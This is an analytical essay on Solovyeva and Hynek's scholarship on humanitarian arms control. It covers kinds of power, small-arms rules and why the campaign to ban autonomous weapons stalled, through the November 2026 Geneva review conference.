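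Hynek (2018), in *Theorizing international security regimes*, had already set out four kinds of power, taken from a scheme that Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall published in 2005. The scheme classifies power by whether it works through what actors do to each other or through the relations that make them what they are, and by whether it is direct or diffuse. The table gives an example of each combination from the history of arms control.

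| Kind of power | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly changes what another does | Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes |
| Institutional | Actors influence others indirectly, through rules and procedures | Supporters of a landmine ban left a UN forum in which any state could block one |
| Structural | Actors occupy unequal positions that define their interests and rights | The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons |
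| Productive | Language and knowledge shape what people take a weapon to be | Campaigners recast the landmine from a normal defensive weapon into a danger to farmers and children |

Productive power has particular importance in the approach because people have to see a weapon as a separate category and as unacceptable before anyone can negotiate a ban. In *Comparing global security regimes* (2018), Hynek applied the scheme to weapons ranging from landmines to nuclear arms, and to drugs and cyber weapons. He drew four features from the comparison, including the constant importance of productive power and how central a weapon is, or seems to be, to military security.

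The 2020 book covers fewer cases over a longer period. It starts in the nineteenth century and goes on to landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons and AWS. A chapter title calls the landmine and cluster munition bans the "resurfacing" of humanitarian disarmament, which implies the campaigners of the 1990s revived an older practice.

Military importance probably explains more of the pattern than language does. Armies lost little by giving up the exploding bullets banned in 1868, and many could give up landmines while they expected no invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they had come to fear a Russian attack, not because they had decided that mines were harmless to civilians. Productive power helps explain how mines became a subject for a ban in the 1990s, but it did not keep these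 five states in the treaty once their security worsened.

The approach shares a weakness with Solovyeva's triangle of options for technological latecomers. Its four kinds of power can describe almost any outcome after the event. Predicting whether states will ban a weapon would require knowing which kind prevails when the four conflict, and the approach alone does not specify this.

In *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* (2021), Solovyeva and Hynek apply the approach to AWS. Attempts to ban these weapons have intensified, as have resistance and blocking coalitions. They consider states, international organisations, campaigners and technology companies. Vincent reports in a master's thesis at Central European University, *In Corporate We Trust* (2023), that they treat productive power as the place where "everything starts", because the way people describe AWS shapes the ethical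 argument. Solovyeva and Hynek find American technology companies inconsistent on the issue and doubt that Russian or Chinese ones can act independently of the state.

Vincent thinks Solovyeva and Hynek underestimate the companies, because a large firm can do without military contracts and can slow a project and put pressure on a government by refusing them. Google refused to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested. But Vincent notes that competitors usually bid for work that one company gives up, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. So far, events support Solovyeva and Hynek's more sceptical view.

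### Small arms and human rights

In *The Paradox of Success* (2022), Solovyeva and Hynek trace how human rights entered the rules on small arms and light weapons through two agreements. These weapons, such as rifles and portable rocket launchers, can be carried by one person or a small crew. They are a difficult case for humanitarian disarmament because every army and police force uses them.

In 2001, states adopted the UN Programme of Action, a set of political commitments against the illicit trade in small arms, with no legal force. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is binding and covers larger weapons too. It doesn't ban any weapon, but it forbids a government to approve an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain other atrocities. In other cases, the government must assess the risk of serious human rights violations and refuse the export if the risk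 is overriding.

Paradoxically, human rights moved from obscurity to prominence while the arms industry gained stronger political and legal protection. The treaty's structure helps explain this. By defining which exports are wrong, it also confirms that the rest are legitimate, so a company whose sale has passed the assessment can point to official approval.

All four kinds of power appear in this history. Campaigners used the language of rights to present gun exports as more than a matter of crime and commerce. Exporting states had the most to lose and were well placed to protect their trade. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. A supplier can also put direct pressure on a government that abuses its citizens by withholding weapons.

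Solovyeva and Hynek conclude that a less ambitious treaty centred on human rights may suit weapons that are common, profitable and hard to stigmatise. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* offers a more radical criticism. It describes the treaty as the high point of more than two decades of campaigning but links weapons control to the entrenchment of militarism.

However, opponents of the trade have sometimes been able to use the rules in court. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations of the laws of war. The Dutch Supreme Court returned the decision to the government in 2025. The case involved aircraft parts, not small arms, but it shows that judges can enforce an assessment, though ministers still carry it out.

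### *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence*

In their 2022 book on AI as a revolution in military affairs, Solovyeva and Hynek describe autonomous weapons as "multi-layered composite systems", in which gradual and revolutionary change occur together. In an attack drone, for example, the motor, camera and explosive are all old technology, and the newest part may be a chip that recognises vehicles. Each component can improve slowly while the combination changes how an army fights.

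King's finding that AI mainly assists human judgement does not rule out a revolution, since the radios in German tanks in 1940 also only assisted their commanders. A lasting change in doctrine and organisation would be better evidence of one. Ukraine and Russia have both made such a change by creating a separate branch for unmanned systems. But most of those systems still have human pilots, so they are better evidence for a revolution in drones than for one in AI.

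A long chapter compares the United States, Russia and China. In 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to preserve its technological lead with autonomy and AI. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its military writers began to describe a future of "intelligentized" warfare. Russia is the latecomer, as it is in Solovyeva's own research, with large ambitions but much less computing power and private investment.

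The three chapters in the second half of the book cover the same subjects as articles by Solovyeva and Hynek. Their titles refer to the dilemmas in AWS (the subject of the 2018 article), "over-securitizing" by the Campaign (2023) and operations of power in regulation (2021). The publisher promises an "impartial analysis", which fits the chapter on the dilemmas better than the one on the Campaign, whose title contains a criticism.

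No academic journal appears to have reviewed either joint book. The main published opinions are the publisher's endorsements for *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament*. Keith Krause of the Geneva Graduate Institute praised it for challenging the "naive optimism" of those who promote humanitarian disarmament. Robert Jervis, a leading American scholar of international politics, wrote that Hynek and Solovyeva had "breathed new life" into the study of regimes. Both men knew the field well, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and neither comment tests the argument against a particular case.

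## Why the campaign to ban autonomous weapons stalled

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and called the following April for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It grew to almost two hundred organisations and won the support of thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates. Ten years after it began, no treaty banned or regulated autonomous weapons. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) try to explain why so much support produced no new law.

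Earlier campaigns made landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers seem shameful to own or use, and each won a ban in much less than a decade. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the same strategy fails with autonomous weapons because these weapons are unusually hard to define and because many people picture them through films such as *The Terminator*. They criticize the Campaign's method but do not question its ethical aims or oppose a ban on lethal machine autonomy.

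### Two scales of autonomy

Solovyeva and Hynek place autonomous weapons on two scales to show how hard the weapons are to define. One scale measures how much of an attack a weapon carries out alone. At the low end, the weapon only supports a person who decides when to fire, for example by flying itself to a set of coordinates. Higher up, it can attack objects such as missiles and radars by itself, and at the top it can attack people. The other scale measures whether the weapon follows a script or adapts to its surroundings and learns. A script can be a computer program or something as simple as a mechanical trigger.

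An autonomous weapon system is high on both scales. It "selects" a human target, "decides" to attack and carries out the attack without human intervention. Solovyeva and Hynek put those two verbs in quotation marks because people train the software and set its starting parameters. The table shows where four older weapons fall on the same scales.

| Weapon | What it does alone | Script or adaptation |
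|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Explodes under anyone who steps on it | Mechanical script; people choose where to lay it |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Follows and hits a target that a pilot has already chosen | Script |
| Harpy drone | Searches an area for enemy radars and dives on one | Script; people choose the area and set the parameters |
| Patriot air defence battery | Tracks and shoots down incoming missiles in its automatic mode | Script with tight limits; operators can override it |

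All four follow scripts, so none of them is an AWS. The missile also falls short on the first scale because a person picks its target. The Harpy and the Patriot fall short because their makers designed them to attack objects, which Solovyeva and Hynek call "non-lethal" engagement.

That label is too generous. Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. So campaigners who want to regulate weapons like the Patriot may have a good reason to use a wider definition, and are not necessarily confused about what the weapons do.

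The scales are more useful for separating AI from autonomy. Software in the American F-35 fighter combines data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot, and China has planned AI systems to advise submarine commanders. Both use AI, but neither makes the decision to fire. The Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov has advertised a module closer to an autonomous weapons system, which would control a gun, distinguish people from machines, rank its targets, choose the number of shots and learn as it operated. Solovyeva and Hynek treat such reports with caution because a company may exaggerate a weapon's abilities to sell it or play them down to avoid criticism.

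### Over-securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a grave threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the leading members of the Copenhagen School of security studies, developed the idea in the 1990s. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when someone describes it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts the description. A health minister who calls an outbreak a threat to the nation, for example, may persuade the public to accept closed borders.

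Solovyeva and Hynek think campaigners can raise too much alarm about a problem. They use the term "over-securitization" when campaigners, intentionally or not, make a problem look far more urgent than it would in a debate among experts, and the added alarm and support don't bring the rule they want any closer. Earlier writers used the word for alarm that creates new dangers, as when policies that treat migration as a threat put refugees' lives at risk.

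One cause of over-securitization is hybridization, in which the range of supporters widens until campaigners, scientists, officials, journalists and the public all help define the threat. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. The heads of more than a hundred technology companies, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, signed another in 2017. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the weapons "morally repugnant" in 2018. The public took part through opinion polls, including an Ipsos poll, publicised by Human Rights Watch, in which 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed killer robots.

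Supporters of a ban contradict one another. Human Rights Watch objects to weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which could include some air defences, while Amnesty International specifies weapons that target humans. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, but the group Stop Autonomous Weapons wrote that they were already here. It was therefore unclear whether a ban would prevent a new weapon or abolish an existing one. Supporters also disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon has to use AI.

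Governments used the confusion. Russia argued in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion. A year later, China said the weapons still had no clear, agreed definition and that many countries believed such weapons did not exist.

Solovyeva and Hynek also blame the campaign's stall on grafting, in which campaigners tie a new cause to fears people already have or rules they already accept. The two scholars took the term from the political scientist Richard Price, who showed how opponents of landmines had drawn on the taboo against chemical weapons. Opponents of autonomous weapons have compared them with weapons of mass destruction, most vividly in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of small drones kill large numbers of people. They have also appealed to the fear that AI could end humanity and to evidence of racial and gender bias in algorithms.

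Opponents of a ban can dispute the comparisons campaigners make. Campaigners cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, but those lasers cause one well-defined injury, permanent blindness, while autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. Defenders of autonomous weapons also say that more accurate weapons would spare civilians. When campaigners warned about AI in general, the United States and China could reply that the same technology improves medicine and the economy.

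The most unusual form of grafting uses science fiction. Solovyeva and Hynek call it "diagonal" because it connects weapons law with popular culture instead of another area of law. Journalists did most of this grafting. The BBC and *Forbes*, for example, illustrated reports on AWS with humanoid robots like the Terminator. The Campaign tried to discourage this from the start, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a supporter of the Campaign, said he had "failed miserably" to persuade journalists to stop using the image.

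But the campaigners had chosen the name "killer robots" themselves, and in 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, used it against them. If the name meant machines like Skynet, the computer network that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films, Ford asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" No government was building Skynet, so Ford could agree with the Campaign without giving up any weapon.

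Solovyeva and Hynek tentatively suggest a more modest approach. Experts would lead the talks and weigh the weapons' benefits as well as their dangers, and governments would seek the strongest agreement they could all accept. But it is hard to decide who counts as an expert. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that scientists who join a campaign unavoidably become biased, but a scientist might join because the evidence is alarming. If joining disqualifies them, the remaining experts will seem less worried than the field as a whole, and almost any campaign will seem to exaggerate.

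### Does this explain the deadlock?

Solovyeva and Hynek support their argument with public statements that they selected as representative. The statements show that the Campaign's supporters were inconsistent and that governments cited the lack of a definition, but not that any government would have accepted a ban if the message had been clearer. A government that wanted the weapons would also complain about definitions to delay politely.

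The comparison with earlier bans has a similar problem. Talks on AWS have taken place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans avoided this by negotiating outside the CCW, without the largest military powers. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers did come from the CCW, but the major powers gave up little by accepting it. Supporters of a ban on AWS have so far stayed in the CCW, and they are seeking limits on weapons that the strongest states want.

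The landmine campaign won its treaty despite relying on a large coalition and emotional appeals. Solovyeva and Hynek accept that many disarmament campaigns involve a wide range of people, but argue that landmines and lasers were easier to define than autonomous weapons. Their explanation therefore depends heavily on how complex a weapon is. It would be stronger if they had examined a complex weapon that states did ban, or a simple one that major powers refused to give up, such as nuclear weapons. These are easy to define and heavily stigmatized, yet no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them.

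In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had already criticised the Campaign for copying the strategy of earlier bans. Like Solovyeva and Hynek, they compare AWS with landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and think the differences matter. But Solovyeva and Hynek would lower the ambition of the talks, whereas Rosert and Sauer still want binding law. They recommend demanding a duty to keep humans in control of force instead of a ban on a category of weapon, which avoids much of the argument about which machines belong to the category. They would also rely more on human dignity than on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better software could weaken that claim.

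The Campaign has since moved somewhat in this direction. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that by 2021 it was defining the weapons more carefully and often dropping the word "fully" before "autonomous". It now asks for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force.

A US survey experiment reported on Duck of Minerva, an academic blog about international politics, directly tested the effect of the name. In it, 500 people answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 one about "killer robots". Their responses differed only slightly, within the survey's margin of error. A majority of Americans opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly opposed".

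This result counts against the idea that the name alarmed the public or put people off. It is much weaker evidence about negotiations between states, because the respondents were all American and none of them had to defend a position in Geneva. Ford needed only an easy way to dismiss the demand, whether or not voters found the phrase ridiculous. The survey suggests that a more sober name would have lost the Campaign little public support, so campaigners had less to gain from "killer robots" than they may have thought.

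Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) argues that governments never act without pressure from civil society, so campaigners need allies in parliaments and proof that the public is on their side. "Never" is an overstatement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972 for their own reasons. But AWS would probably not have reached the agenda so early without the Campaign. In 2019 the Campaign counted 28 states that wanted a ban. At the midpoint of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding agreement could regulate some of the weapons without banning them, but they are still hard to reconcile with the view that the Campaign's methods drove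 governments away in general.

### The negotiations in 2026

States first discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over the work in 2017. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The following month 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was one fewer than the 164 that supported the first such resolution in committee in 2023. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but no single state can block them.

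The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

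Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, which was unrelated to autonomous weapons, and delegates had to meet informally all week. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the dispute in Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed over the last two days of talks. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument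 that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both theverb and the phrase. By half past three both were gone, and the final text told states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement to continue talks for two more years without a commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the agreement a "significant achievement". There is still no treaty specifically on AWS, although the general laws of war apply to them.

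Solovyeva and Hynek forecast that strong stigmatization would not produce a ban, and so far it has not. Their explanation is less convincing. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, the September text should have made the November talks easier. Supporters of a treaty also repeatedly lowered their demands to find something every state would accept, which is close to what Solovyeva and Hynek recommended, and Russia still refused to negotiate. This is not a perfect test, because the September report was heavily diluted and a decade of talk about killer robots may already have hardened some positions. But the interests of the major powers and the consensus rule explain the result more simply.

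The American voting record supports this view. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against the one in 2025 after a change of president. The Campaign's language had not changed enough to explain the reversal.

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. If the work planned for 2027 and 2028 fails, Rauf thinks they might follow the example of the "Oslo Process", the talks outside the CCW that produced the cluster munitions ban. A treaty reached that way would show that a ban is possible despite complexity and science fiction. But it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with the landmine ban.
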